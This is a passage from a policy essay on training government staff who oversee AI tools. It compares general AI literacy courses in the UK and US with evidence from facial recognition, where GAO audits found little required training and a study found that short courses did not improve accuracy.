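Legislators have some good reasons to require attendance at training rather than a particular score. An inspector can check a training register in minutes, while scoring one reviewer reliably takes a great many seeded errors. A legal pass mark would also tempt agencies to make the seeded errors easy. Neither reason justifies letting an agency go without any measurement, because an estimate for the whole office is much easier to get than a reliable score for each reviewer.

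### Courses for everybody

Most government AI courses are for the whole workforce or for people who buy technology. In June 2025 the British government announced AI training for civil servants in England and Wales, who number more than 400,000. It mainly aimed to get more of them using AI tools. That goal makes sense for staff who draft letters, but overseers have to notice when they should not use a tool's output.

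In the United States, the AI Training Act of 2022 requires the Office of Management and Budget to provide training for federal staff who buy or manage AI. Topics include how AI works, what it can do for the government, and risks such as discrimination and threats to privacy. The General Services Administration ran sessions in 2023 that drew about 4,800 people from 78 agencies, and in 2024 it offered separate tracks for buyers, leaders and technical staff.

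This audience includes the managers who choose a fraud system and set its threshold, so the courses could prevent some mistakes before any reviewer sees a flag. But the statute requires little evaluation of the programme beyond measuring participation and collecting participants' feedback. High attendance and positive feedback would make the programme look successful even if the contracts officials wrote afterwards were no better.

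M-25-21 requires large agencies to have a strategy that includes general AI literacy for non-specialist staff. It separately requires operators of high-impact systems to be trained on the system they use. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) recommends more support for general AI literacy. One reason to do so is that chatbots are already widespread. An OMB official said in a conference speech, reported by FedScoop, that more than three-quarters of the large agencies had given at least one major AI chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025. Some of those employees may be using a chatbot to summarise claimants' files, and an agency cannot write a separate course for every such use.

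General courses also cost much less per person, since one recording can serve every department. A course on the benefits agency's score would have perhaps a dozen students and need rewriting each time the tax authority changed its payroll codes. This probably explains why governments announce so many general courses.

### Courses for facial recognition

Facial recognition is one of the few kinds of system for which there is public evidence on training. In September 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on seven law enforcement agencies that used facial recognition services from outside suppliers. All seven started using the services without requiring training in facial recognition, and their staff ran about 60,000 searches while they had no requirement. By April 2023 only two of the agencies had begun to require training.

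The FBI offered a suitable course in facial recognition. FBI officials had told colleagues that certain staff had to take it before using one of the facial recognition services, but in practice the bureau only recommended it. Of the 196 staff who had used the service, ten had completed the course.

Higher attendance might have helped less than hoped. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, published in 2019 by Alice Towler, David White and colleagues, tested people's accuracy before and after courses used to train practitioners. Courses lasting from an hour to half a day did not make people more accurate, although 93 per cent of the trainees thought they had improved. A three-day course improved accuracy only modestly. An agency that evaluated the short courses by asking for feedback, as the AI Training Act requires for its own programme, would have concluded that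 they worked.
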